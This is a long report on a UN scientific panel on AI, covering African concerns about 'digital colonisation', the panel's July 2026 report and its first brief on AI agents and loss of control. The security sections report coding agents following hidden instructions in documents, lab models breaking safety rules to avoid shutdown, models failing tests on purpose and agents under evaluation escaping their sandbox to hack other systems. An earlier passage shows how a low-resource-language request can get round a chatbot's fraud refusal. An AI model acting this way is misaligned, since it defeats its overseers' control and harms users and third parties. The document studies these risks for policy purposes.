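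Some outlets presented her opinion as a finding of the panel. Brandcom's *AI Set To Fuel Africa’s Digital Colonization, UN Panel Warns* said a UN panel had issued a "stark warning", though the panel had not yet published anything. It also said the panel was working to foster local AI development, which is Dieng's goal but not part of the panel's mandate. In July, Camara's *Inclusion, données, expertises* quoted the UN's scientific report as warning that Africa could become "a colony of AI". The panel's chapter on the AI divide is much drier, warning that countries relying on foreign models may lose "practical control" over standards and safeguards.

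### The argument and the proposal

Dieng's published remarks are short, but they contain an argument with four premises:

1. Companies train the most powerful AI systems mainly on Western data, which does not reflect the diversity of the world's people.
2. They hire Africans to label data, often for low pay and without proper legal protection.
3. They use African data without paying for it, so the profits and the control go abroad.
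4. If Africa only imports these systems, it will stay dependent on the companies that make them.

She concludes that Africa needs local systems, built with local context, to solve local problems.

She wants African countries to do this together. "We need practical collaboration across the continent in technology," she said, as quoted by Brandcom. Shared languages are one good reason to collaborate. People speak Hausa in both Nigeria and Niger, and Swahili in several East African countries, so one well-made set of recordings in each language could serve all its speakers.

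Governments already have a framework for such cooperation in the African Union's *Stratégie Continentale sur l’Intelligence Artificielle* (2024), a strategy for using AI to promote development across the continent. But Emmanuel Elolo Agbenonwossi, a consultant who worked on Guinea's AI strategy, complained in Ecofin Agency's *Africa Risks Becoming a Testing Ground, Not a Builder* (2026) that Africa's digital strategies remain underfunded.

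### Earlier uses of the phrase

The comparison with colonialism predates Dieng's warning. *Artificial intelligence, digital colonialism, and the implications for Africa's future development* (Salami, 2024) traces it through earlier work. In 2018 the researcher Michael Kwet wrote about foreign control of the basic design of digital systems. In 2020 Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist, applied the idea to AI, arguing that Western "AI solutions" to social problems leave Africa dependent on Western infrastructure while people neglect local products.

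UN News used the phrase before the panel existed, in its January 2024 article *AI expert warns of 'digital colonization' in Africa*. The expert was Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, who is also Senegalese and was a member of the High-Level Advisory Body that later proposed the panel. "The biggest threat for me is colonization," he said. He feared that multinational companies would impose their products across the continent and leave no room for local ones. He also regretted that most African AI experts work elsewhere, as Dieng does.

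Ndiaye also feared that companies would use Africans as guinea pigs for new technology. As an example, Salami says that Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy, tested its tools for influencing voters in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, intending to use them later in American and British elections. That order is plausible for Nigeria, but Kenya voted after the 2016 American election that made the company notorious.

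### African languages

The evidence for Dieng's claim about training data is good, although "Western" is a little too narrow. According to the report the UN published in July, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions produced 35, and the rest of the world produced 13. About a third were Chinese, but that is little help to most Africans, since a model from Beijing does not necessarily handle Wolof, the main language of Senegal, any better than one from California.

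Africans speak more than 2,000 languages. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes the dominance of English and a few other languages in large models as a threat to the continent. The panel estimates that more than 1,000 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages now have the digital material and social conditions for developers to include them properly. Developers could do much more for those languages with their current means. For most of the others, someone must first record speakers and collect texts, which more computing power cannot replace.

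This shortage led to the dangerous Tigrinya mistranslations that the panel reported. It also weakens protection against misuse. The panel found that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. It also warned that safeguards may not fit how people use technology locally, and mentioned scams that use mobile money, a system for sending cash by phone.

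Suppose a fraudster in Kampala, Uganda, asks a chatbot in English to write a message impersonating a bank. The chatbot will probably refuse, because its developers trained it on many English examples of this kind of fraud. He then asks in Luganda, a major Ugandan language, for a polite text telling a stranger that he sent her money by mistake and asking her to return it, though he never sent any. If the developers did little safety training in Luganda, the chatbot is more likely to write this message.

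The victim may also have less protection. A spam filter designed to catch fake bank websites could miss a message that contains only a name, an amount and a phone number. Translating the English safety training into Luganda would help with the language, but the developers would still need to know how mobile-money fraud works. That knowledge is the kind of local context Dieng wants. An American company could also get it by hiring and listening to people in Kampala, so the example does not prove that Uganda needs its own model.

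### Data work in Kenya

Data labelling means adding the information a model needs to learn from an example, such as a label marking a paragraph as violent. Content moderators do related work, deciding which posts a social network should remove. Both jobs can involve looking at disturbing material all day.

Salami describes Sama, a Californian company that supplied such work to large technology firms. Around 200 Kenyans moderated content for Facebook through Sama, and some earned as little as $1.50 an hour. Moderators in Nairobi who worked on ChatGPT also complained of low pay, trauma and abrupt dismissals.

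These cases support Dieng's description, but they date from 2023 or earlier, and $1.50 was the lowest pay, not the average. Salami adds that investigations and court action led to a review of the situation at Sama, so the figures don't show what data workers earn in 2026. They also need to be compared with pay for other local jobs, since a wage that looks tiny in California may be ordinary in Nairobi. Local pay levels don't reduce the psychological harm, however, as a Kenyan worker is no less likely than an American one to have nightmares after watching a killing.

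Dieng also said there was no proper legal framework. That is too strong if it means workers have no way to complain, since some went to court, but it is fairer as a description of patchy rules. According to Salami, 36 of Africa's 54 countries had data protection laws by 2023, and only 26 of those had an authority to enforce them. Even a good privacy law mainly protects the people the data describes, and does not set labellers' wages or pay for their counselling.

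African ownership would not solve this problem. A Kenyan company could pay its labellers just as badly, and building models for African languages would create more labelling work. Better labour law would help these workers even if American companies still owned every model they worked on.

Cooperation between countries would help here too. If Kenya alone required higher pay and limits on exposure to graphic material, companies could move the work to Uganda or Ghana. Moving it would be harder if several governments adopted the same rules, so Dieng's proposal may be at least as useful for raising labour standards as for building models.

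### Who profits from African data

The claim that companies take African data without paying for it is harder to test. Salami cites Free Basics, a Facebook programme that gave people in poorer countries free access to parts of the internet while collecting data about what they did there. Users got that access in return, though few could have known what their data was worth.

This claim is also in tension with the one about Western training data. If African data makes up only a small part of what companies use to train their models, it cannot account for much of the models' value. Dieng could answer that scarce data is valuable to companies that need it to reach new customers. A company that wants customers in northern Nigeria, for example, needs good Hausa recordings. The people who made them could ask for a high price if they negotiated together, though each would probably get very little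 alone.

According to the panel, private companies produced 91% of the notable models of 2025. Their managers therefore decide which languages to support and which safety tests to run, and they have more reason to consider paying customers than speakers of small languages.

### Computing power and dependence

Nine-tenths of the largest AI clusters' capacity is in the United States and China, and Africa shares the remaining tenth with Europe, Japan, India and the rest of the world. Camara puts the continent's share of the world's data centres at less than 1%, although nearly a fifth of humanity lives there. That figure may overstate Africa's share of computing capacity, because a small server hall in Dakar counts the same as a giant AI site in Tennessee.

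Camara also reports that only 38% of Africans used the internet in 2024. Most people on the continent first needed to get online before they could use any chatbot, African or American.

Dependence on foreign suppliers is a real risk. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, also warned in a statement published by the UN that AI could "leave communities dependent on systems built without them in mind". If a country runs its hospitals on a foreign company's model, the company can raise the price or withdraw the service, and a foreign government might pressure it to do so.

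But a country can avoid some of this without building a model from scratch. Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that determine how the models work, so anyone with suitable computers can download them, run them and train them further on local data. The United Nations report lists two advantages: sensitive data can stay in the country, and the developer cannot revoke access. A serious drawback, according to the report, is that further training can weaken or remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot see or stop misuse.

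Dieng's "local AI systems" could include adapted models of this kind, which would make her conclusion much more practical than it first sounds. If she meant that Africa should train its own rivals to the leading models, cost is a far bigger obstacle.

### Quick benefits and high costs

Imported AI can help people now, including patients who need treatment before an African model is ready, which may take five years. In addition to citing the Kenyan studies of AI support for health workers, the panel reports that health workers in Rwanda responded well to a tool that translated to and from Kinyarwanda, the national language.

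The reply is that buying now can make building later more difficult. Once a ministry has trained its staff on one company's product and stored its records there, a local competitor may never get a chance. This is what Ndiaye meant when he worried about leaving no room for local solutions. The risk is not a reason to refuse a tool that works, and governments can reduce it by insisting on contracts that let them keep their data and change suppliers.

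Cost is the harder objection to building at home. Nigeria is investing $2 billion in 90,000 kilometres of fibre-optic cable, its technology minister, Bosun Tijani, said in Africa Renewal's *Africa and artificial intelligence*. That money pays only for the connections. According to the panel's figures, Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle were together making capital investments of about $650 billion a year in early 2026, which works out to $2 billion in little more than a day.

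Tijani also said that Nigeria was training 3 million people in technical skills, 4% of them, or 120,000, in AI and machine learning. He warned that they would not get the opportunity to take part without supporting infrastructure. Without it, some would presumably leave, as other African experts already have.

No African country can outspend these companies, and even the whole continent would struggle to. But a program that recognises crop disease or answers questions about malaria in Hausa does not have to write software or prove theorems. Several countries could share the cost of the data and computers for such programs. The panel suggested that developing AI may now take coalitions of countries that pool their money, data, energy and talent.

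Some of this work has begun, often with foreign help. Digital Watch's *Responsible AI for Shared Prosperity* describes a session where new projects for African and Asian languages were announced. The speakers included the head of an African languages hub and representatives of the Gates Foundation, Microsoft and Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a public research funder. Such projects may give Africans more control over how AI works in their languages, but they also replace some dependence on sellers with dependence on donors, whose priorities can also change.

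### Whether "colonisation" is the right word

Selling a chatbot is not much like colonial rule, in which foreign powers took land by force, governed without consent and made people work for them. African governments can tax the seller, regulate the product or ban it, and a data worker can resign, even if the other jobs available are worse. The term "digital colonisation" also covers low pay, loss of privacy and poor service in local languages, each of which needs a different remedy.

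Ndiaye defended the comparison in September 2026. He said that colonialism historically involved control of resources, knowledge and "terms of exchange", and that he saw all three in the way AI affects Africa (Democracy Now!, *Colonial AI*, 2026). His best point is about the terms of exchange, since a Kenyan labelling firm with one large foreign client has little say over the price of its work.

The same is true of a small Polish factory that supplies a German carmaker, but few people would call that colonisation. The African case is different because foreigners have taken resources from the continent for centuries on terms that Africans did not set, and many African countries still have weak infrastructure and regulators. Salami argues that these conditions give the technology companies much of their power.

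The comparison with colonialism is therefore reasonable as a warning about who sets the terms, but it is a poor guide to policy. It can also direct attention to the wrong country. Salami lists Huawei, the Chinese company that helped install Kenya's 4G network, among the possible sources of foreign influence. A government that worried only about the West might become dependent on Chinese companies instead.

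### Other African members of the panel

Tegawendé Bissyandé of Burkina Faso shares many of Dieng's concerns but focuses more on what African researchers can contribute than on what foreign companies take. He is a professor at the University of Luxembourg and the founding coordinator of CITADEL, an AI research centre in Burkina Faso. According to AI4D, he promised to argue for assessments that "centre the lived realities of developing countries", including their languages and their problems with AI safety and security. He also said that CITADEL had shown that investing in local talent brings benefits well beyond national borders.

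Joyce Nakatumba-Nabende aims to bring the panel evidence from the Global South, a more modest goal than building African systems and one that fits the mandate more easily. She is already doing some of what Dieng proposes. Her laboratory at Makerere University in Uganda works on national priorities and helps strengthen a network of AI laboratories across Africa, according to IDRC's *AI for Development research partners appointed to the UN’s new expert panel*.

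Both their centres belong to a programme that IDRC runs with the British Foreign Office. Foreign money can support research that Africans lead, and Dieng did not argue against all such funding. But the laboratories would be more secure if African governments paid a larger share.

Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, the Ethiopian member, heads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya. In allAfrica's *Africa Needs Its Own AI Solutions, Not Borrowed Ones, Says Expert* (2026), he advised African countries to decide which problems they want to solve before choosing the technology, infrastructure and data. This advice is sensible regardless of his employer, and it could lead a country to import one system and build another, depending on the problem. Like Dieng, he wants countries to cooperate "instead of each starting from scratch".

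### What developing countries asked of the panel

Governments raised many of the same issues when the co-chairs briefed the General Assembly in June, according to UN Transcripts. The Group of 77 and China asked what concrete recommendations the panel was considering to give developing countries fair access to technology and infrastructure. It also asked how to pay for this, how to encourage companies and countries to share technology, and how to overcome barriers from intellectual property and limited access to data.

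Uganda's delegate came closest to Dieng's complaint about data, saying that the Global South must be more than "a mere repository for raw data harvesting" and asking the panel to study ways of sharing the profits. The delegate also said that Uganda lacks the basic scientific infrastructure to evaluate advanced AI systems. A government without it has to rely on the seller's claims about how well a product works.

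Bangladesh asked how to stop dependence on large technology companies "from being leveraged against developing countries". It also worried about jobs in garments, farming, freelancing and outsourced office work. Data labelling is often outsourced too, so AI could eventually eliminate some of the jobs whose conditions Dieng wants to improve, a difficulty her argument leaves out.

Kenya asked for independent oversight of AI systems and for attention to their practical effects in different fields, since the risks in health care differ from those in farming or banking. Its concerns included bias, misinformation, privacy, job losses, and poor access to computing power and data. It did not mention the data workers in Dieng's example. Its diplomats may have had only three minutes to speak, or the government may value the jobs and not want to deter employers.

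Bengio replied that making recommendations would quickly politicise the panel. Ressa said the members had paid significant attention to languages. Neither answered at the meeting Bangladesh's question about dependence.

Algeria's delegate asked where developing countries with limited resources should concentrate their efforts. Dieng could answer that in an interview, but the panel cannot tell a government what to buy or build. The panel could publish figures on how well the leading models work in, for example, 50 African languages. A health ministry could then use those figures to avoid paying for a system that fails in its patients' language.

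## The preliminary report of July 2026

The members had already approved their report when governments made these requests to the co-chairs in June. The United Nations published the report, which has 58 pages and 386 references, on 1 July. Ressa told reporters that day that the panel had written it in "about a month and a half" and that its figures ran through May, according to the UN's transcript of the launch.

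This report is only preliminary because the panel had little time to prepare it. The panel must present its findings at the Global Dialogue, and the first Dialogue opened less than five months after the Assembly appointed the members. The members described the report as a baseline for consulting outside experts before the "first comprehensive report", which the United Nations promised for 2027.

The full report is due for the second Dialogue in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* web page. Members have about ten months to write it and must also produce thematic briefs in that time. The page offers the preliminary report's executive summary in all six official UN languages but its full text only in English and French, so an official who reads only Arabic or Spanish can't check the evidence for the panel's conclusions.

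### What AI can do

The report has four parts. The first explains why AI differs from earlier technologies, and the second draws eight general conclusions. The third covers the seven subjects of the working groups, and the fourth lists gaps in the evidence and the panel's next steps. The second and third parts overlap a good deal, probably because separate groups wrote them in a hurry.

The report's first general conclusion is that AI is improving faster than anyone can measure or govern it. The evidence comes mostly from benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be too hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science, the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%. On the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, it rose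 from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026.

Another measure is how long a human expert would need to do the software tasks that an AI agent can finish by itself. The panel reports that this time doubles every four to seven months. If agents can do two-hour tasks today, in a year they would manage 16-hour tasks at the faster rate, but tasks of less than seven hours at the slower one.

The panel also explains that benchmark scores can mislead, because a model may have memorised the answers during training, and a test on which every model scores nearly 100% can't distinguish between them. Tucker and colleagues object that the panel warns about companies testing their own products and then relies on evidence from those companies and organisations close to them. The objection is fair for the figure that AI writes 75% of developers' new code, which outsiders can't easily check. It is weaker for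 the benchmark scores, because the panel took most of them from Epoch AI, a research group that does not build the models.

### Benefits that depend on how people use AI

The panel's main finding on science, health, education and agriculture is that AI helps most when developers build it for a specific task and its users have been prepared. AI helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The software could only detect the disease, but the screening saved the sight of thousands because a network of clinics already existed to treat them.

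The best evidence in this part is an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, and those with a tutoring version that gave hints instead of answers did 127% better. But on a later test, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than those who had practised without AI. The tutoring version reduced this harm.

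The executive summary sometimes makes stronger claims than the chapters do. It says that automated chemistry laboratories have increased "the speed of materials discovery" more than tenfold, but the chapters report a tenfold increase in data. A laboratory can produce ten times as many measurements without finding ten times as many useful materials. Many ministers will read only the summary, so the panel should have caught the discrepancy.

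### Jobs and growth

The economic findings are the most cautious. In occupations exposed to AI, employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 15% relative to other workers, but Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The panel takes this contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. That is plausible, but the American figure covers young workers in exposed jobs and the Danish data are broader, so the two findings may conflict less than they seem to.

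Growth forecasts vary even more. The lowest are for a productivity gain of less than 1% over ten years, and mid-range ones are for a GDP gain of 5% to 7%. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply, and workers' share of income drops from around 60% towards zero.

The panel cites a survey of economists and other forecasters to support this range, but describes the result inconsistently. The main text gives 1.2% a year as AI's contribution to American productivity growth by 2030, while a footnote gives it as total productivity growth, in which case AI's share must be smaller.

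According to the same footnote, most of the experts' disagreement remained even when they assumed the same progress in AI, so they disagreed mainly about how labour markets would adapt. At the launch, Bengio told reporters nearly the opposite, that economists typically differ because they have "a different mental picture of where AI will go". If the footnote is right, better forecasts of AI's abilities will resolve less of the disagreement about jobs than he suggested.

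### Security and deceptive behaviour

The security chapter centres on Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that is very good at finding flaws in software. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. With the help of such models, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Criminals could use the same ability to find the flaws first. AI agents are also targets. Attackers got coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts by hiding instructions in documents the agents read.

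The panel defines deception as an AI system systematically misleading people or other agents about what it knows, plans or can do. It reports that systems in laboratories have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

Together these two abilities would undermine safety tests. For example, a company might test whether its new model could help someone break into a power station's computers. If the model recognised the test, it could fail on purpose, and the company would release it believing it was harmless. The panel concludes that nobody can guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that there are not yet reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems.

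These are serious conclusions, and the panel gives little detail to support them. It cites a 2024 survey of research on AI deception for the claim about avoiding shutdown, but does not name the models, describe their instructions, or give the share of trials in which they disobeyed. A minister would want to know whether this happened once in a hundred trials or in most of them. The members returned to the subject in their September brief.

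This chapter also covers the environment, but only in a single bullet point that gives no figures for energy, water or emissions. The panel blames a lack of standard measurements and has promised a thematic brief.

### Persuasion, rights and children

The panel reports that extra training can increase a language model's persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions by up to 27%. It also cites research in which false claims were as persuasive as true ones. This is worrying for elections, though voters can ignore the messages, unlike participants in an experiment, who have to read them.

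The members are less consistent about what has happened in real elections. In one chapter they write that deepfakes, realistic AI-made fakes of people, have "heavily influenced" elections. In another they describe several cases, including the Romanian presidential election that the country's constitutional court annulled, and say that experts disagree about AI's role. The second, more careful account fits the evidence better. Researchers found 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries in the year to July 2024, but that count doesn't show how many people changed their vote because of them.

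The evidence on children is more concrete. An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the Global South have had their images turned into sexual deepfakes. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos of child abuse in 2025.

The panel also examines sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users and flatter them. At least 24% of American adults use chatbots for therapy or companionship, and studies found harmful responses in 9% of interactions. The executive summary links sycophancy to "documented deaths", but later chapters make clear that the cause of these deaths is still in dispute, because the families' claims against the companies come from court cases.

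### The AI divide

The panel defines the AI divide as a gap in access, but argues that countries also need computing infrastructure, skilled people, and officials who can understand and regulate the technology. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. Most governments in rich countries also lack the technical staff to keep up, so the divide is partly between AI companies and everyone else.

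Control of the supply chain is even more concentrated than the American and Chinese shares of computing power suggest. A single company has at least 80% of the world market at each of three steps: ASML in machines for printing the most advanced chips, TSMC in making the chips, and Nvidia in designing those used for AI. A government could give every citizen a chatbot and still have no say over the supply chain. The panel writes that shared financing, such as Guterres's proposed Global Fund on AI, "may help".

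### The evidence dilemma

The "evidence dilemma", a term the panel shares with the International AI Safety Report, connects these chapters. Governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but if they wait until it is conclusive, it may be too late to prevent harm.

Bengio said at the launch that studying AI's effect on employment takes one or two years, during which the models keep improving. A government that waits for a firm result will learn how older models affected the labour market, while one that acts on early signs may spend heavily on retraining people whose jobs were safe.

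Bengio suggested looking for decisions that would make sense in several possible futures. He said AI progress might plateau within months, although he saw no evidence of this, or might speed up because AI systems help design their successors. A rule that companies must report serious accidents would be useful in either case and easy to repeal. A ban on large models would be much harder to justify if progress stopped by itself.

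The panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and lists ways to shorten the delay. Testers can use realistic tasks, which are harder to memorise than quiz questions. Researchers can look inside models for signs of dangerous behaviour, and companies can track what their systems do after release. Ressa added that official statisticians and independent testers need access to developers' data. Without it, they must rely on what the companies choose to share.

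The dilemma between acting early and waiting for more evidence offers governments no standard for how much evidence is enough. Used carelessly, it can justify almost any precaution, because nobody can prove that waiting is safe. Acting early can also do harm, such as keeping a useful medical tool from patients. The panel describes the general problem well, but it does not take a particular decision and compare the harms of acting early with those of waiting.

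The report sometimes makes recommendations, despite its mandate. In the chapter on governance, the members found more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from laws to voluntary codes, but little evidence on which ones work. Yet elsewhere they write that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems", and that the "most urgent governance shift required" is from policing individual posts to regulating the systems that spread them. Both ideas may be right, but the words "needed" and "required" make them recommendations. A government that dislikes the advice could use these sentences to dismiss the findings around them.

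### How the report expresses doubt

The AI panel has no fixed scale for expressing probability, unlike the IPCC, which uses "likely" to mean a probability of at least 66%. The panel writes that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but "may" could mean one chance in three or one in ten thousand. Calibrated language, which Tucker and colleagues asked for, would help readers tell which. The members probably could not have agreed on a number in six weeks, but they could have reported how widely their own estimates varied.

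A few passages express almost no doubt. The chapter on AI science describes the field as moving "ultimately" towards self-improving systems, and its list of long-term developments includes "exponential acceleration of the technology". Bengio, the co-chair best known for warning about AI, was more cautious at the launch. He called self-improvement "just one plausible scenario" and said he was agnostic about when it might come.

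The final part separates what researchers have found from what they still don't know, and the executive summary would be more useful if it did the same. The final part lists seven areas in which the panel cannot draw confident conclusions, including productivity, jobs, the environment and the effects of AI on society as a whole. On biological weapons, the members write that AI is lowering the expertise an attacker needs, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood.

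The passages on elections and growth forecasts show that outside experts disagree, but no finding carries a minority view from the panel's own members.

### What events have overtaken

Part of the report was out of date on the day it appeared. The panel described Anthropic's voluntary decision to limit access to Mythos as an example of companies controlling their own technology. But in June the US Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to disable two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for 18 days, as Tucker and colleagues recount. A reporter pointed out at the report's launch that the government had lifted the order only the night before.

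The benchmark figures were soon out of date too. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised fourth tier of FrontierMath, according to QbitAI's "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" (September 2026). The panel had covered the three easier tiers. It had also expected that agents would "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days. By December the leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

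Failures of control have also occurred outside the laboratory. Tanner and colleagues report that at a meeting on 23 July, one participant brought up a breach of internal data and credentials at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The breach happened during OpenAI's tests of unreleased models. By December, both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Reuters (December 2026).

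All this strengthens the panel's main warning, but people should stop quoting its scores as the current state of AI. The findings on languages, concentrated computing power and untested governance will probably stay current longer than the scores.

### Did the panel define people out of AI?

In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026), Eryk Salvaggio, who researches AI and the humanities at the University of Cambridge, argued that the report's definition of AI leaves out the people who build it. He compared it with the definitions of the OECD and the EU's AI Act. The table gives their wording.

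| Element | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act, 2024 | UN panel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | "machine-based system" | "machine-based system" | "machine-based system" | "machine systems" |
| Objectives | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" | "explicit or implicit" | No mention |
| Design | "designed to operate" | No mention | "designed to operate" | No mention |
| Autonomy | "varying levels" | Systems "vary" | "varying levels" | "varying degrees" |
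| Adaptiveness | No mention | Systems "vary" after deployment | Systems "may exhibit" it after deployment | "varying degrees" |
| What the system does | Makes outputs | "infers" how to generate outputs | "infers" how to generate outputs | "perceive, learn and act"; "infer" how to generate outputs |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Adds content | Same as OECD, 2023 | Adds actions |
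| Influence on surroundings | "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" | No mention |
| Source of learning | No mention | No mention | No mention | "experience represented by data" |

The OECD's first definition refers to people twice, as the source of the objectives and, by implication, as designers. The 2023 version removed both references, and the EU restored only the designer. The panel's definition leaves out both designers and objectives, and describes the data that companies collected as the system's "experience". Salvaggio calls this a "system from nowhere". He worries that countries without AI researchers may copy the panel's wording into their laws, and then find it harder to say who is responsible when something goes wrong.

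The panel has a good defence, starting with the phrase "human-defined". The OECD had dropped the phrase three years earlier, and there are sound reasons to leave it out. Developers choose how to train a model, but it can learn to pursue something they did not intend, which researchers call misalignment. If a company trains a chatbot to get high ratings from users, the chatbot may learn to flatter them because people like flattery, even though nobody set that as the goal. A law that covered only human-defined objectives might let the company argue that its mistake was outside the rules.

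The definitions also serve different purposes. The EU's definition determines which products a law covers, and other articles place duties on the companies that supply and use them. The panel was introducing the subject to ministers and began with "broadly speaking". Elsewhere in the report, the panel does discuss the people behind AI, saying that companies design most of the safety tests for their own systems and that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable". Bengio told reporters that AI is not "some God-given thing" but is "developed by humans under societal rules and incentives".

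This defence explains why the panel left out "human-defined" better than it explains why the panel left out "designed". The EU's wording allows for unintended goals and still implies a designer. The panel could have written just as accurately that AI systems are machines that people design and train.

Salvaggio is also right about some sentences. The panel writes that chatbots "have developed sycophancy" to prolong conversations, which implies that the chatbots did this deliberately. Companies trained them with methods that rewarded agreement and then released them. The distinction matters because regulators can tell a company to change its training but can't penalize a chatbot. The panel also doesn't name the company when it describes a 14-year-old's death after conversations with a chatbot, although it freely names companies when it describes technical achievements.

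He also complains that the workers who label data are almost absent from the report. The panel mentions them only indirectly, when it calls human-labelled data a bottleneck and lists annotation as part of a supply chain that needs more study. The gap is surprising because Dieng had spoken publicly about these workers only months earlier.

His argument about motives is weaker. He suggests that Bengio's warnings of catastrophe give AI companies free advertising by making their products sound powerful. They may, but that doesn't affect whether the warnings are true.

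### Other assessments

*First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), from Fudan University in China, was one of the warmest reviews. It praised the panel for replacing "a competition of opinions" with shared evidence, welcomed the attention to the Global South as a participant in AI development and not just a customer, and said that listing the evidence gaps showed a responsible scientific attitude. The review is right that a government with few experts now has one place to start reading. Its praise for the experts' "high degree of scientific consensus" is less convincing, because the text gives no way to measure that consensus.

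The review included useful requests for future work on topics such as liability for damage caused by AI agents, the rights of artists and writers, and what would happen if revenue failed to justify the huge investment in AI. It also highlighted the two Chinese members and China's open models, so national pride may explain some of its favorable tone.

In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, Bradley McNeil (2026), a doctoral researcher at McMaster University in Canada, credited the panel with discussing the economic power behind AI more directly than earlier UN documents. But McNeil saw a contradiction between the panel's warning that a few companies control AI and its wish for more countries to use it, which would bring those companies more customers. A country can build its own data centre and still depend on Nvidia's chips, Microsoft's cloud services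 and OpenAI's models. A Global Fund that relied on donations from the same companies could deepen this dependence.

McNeil has identified a real tension, but the panel does more than call for faster adoption. It repeats that access without skills and institutions brings little benefit, and it discusses open-weight models as a way to reduce dependence. McNeil also faults the panel for not recommending reforms to redistribute control, but its mandate forbids such recommendations. He could fairly ask the members to compare how much independence different policies have given countries in practice, since that is a question of evidence.

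Tucker and colleagues had a different complaint, that the panel put advanced models and catastrophic risk ahead of the everyday harms and inequalities of existing systems without explaining why. The table of contents doesn't fully support this, since five of the eight general conclusions are about inequality, practical benefits, false information and human rights. They argued more convincingly that the panel gave too little attention to rules already in force, such as China's regulations on algorithms. Governments choosing a policy need to know how it has worked where it has already been tried.

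### How Geneva received the report

The panel presented its findings on 6 July, straight after the opening ceremony of the first Global Dialogue. eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) lists a one-hour session for this, out of two full days. The organisers' and guests' attendance figures differ. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, while *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, gives over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries.

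On the eve of the meeting, Ressa said the UN was the body that could deal with AI collectively and asked, "will its Member States move?", as quoted in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). In the earlier consultations, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first.

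The speeches in Geneva showed similar differences. The EU wanted governments to start from credible and independent science, and warned of a "race to the bottom", according to Tanner and colleagues. The American delegate talked about adoption and growth. The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, wanted financing and measurable progress on governments' existing commitments, according to its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026).

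The experts whom Tanner and colleagues brought together on 23 July were fairly positive. Several described the Dialogue as a glass half full and credited the panel with giving the UN an account of AI that went beyond capacity-building to safety and security. Others found the discussion in Geneva abstract and saw no clear way forward.

The co-chairs of the Dialogue, López and Tammsaar, later published a summary with four "areas of emerging convergence", which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

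- AI holds great promise for development if countries weigh its risks and build capacity, "not access alone".
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries benefit, so they need investment and cooperation.
- Governments and companies must protect human rights, and especially children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

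The first two are very close to the panel's account of the AI divide, and the third matches its concern for children. The co-chairs may have taken these points from the report, but developing countries had been making the first two for years. The panel could influence governments more easily on issues where they already agreed with it.

The four points leave out much of what the panel had called urgent. They do not mention deceptive behaviour, loss of control, independent testing or the evidence dilemma, although safe and trustworthy AI was one of the four themes on the agenda. The co-chairs could list only points on which governments were converging, and a demand for outside tests of advanced models would have divided governments. But the panel's strongest warnings were in these areas, and after 40 scientists had worked for a month and a half, the co-chairs could not present even a general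 sentence about them as common ground.

Governments will hold another Dialogue in New York in May 2027, when they should have the comprehensive report. The Assembly has so far not provided for any later Dialogues, although the panel's members will serve until 2029.

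## The first thematic brief: AI agents and the loss of human control

The panel warned in its July report that nothing guarantees that AI agents will follow instructions. About ten days later, agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The panel examined the breach in its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, released on 21 September 2026.

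### What happened at OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI tested how well two of its models could hack. It ran them as agents in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have kept them off the internet, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI, an unreleased research model did most of the hacking, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

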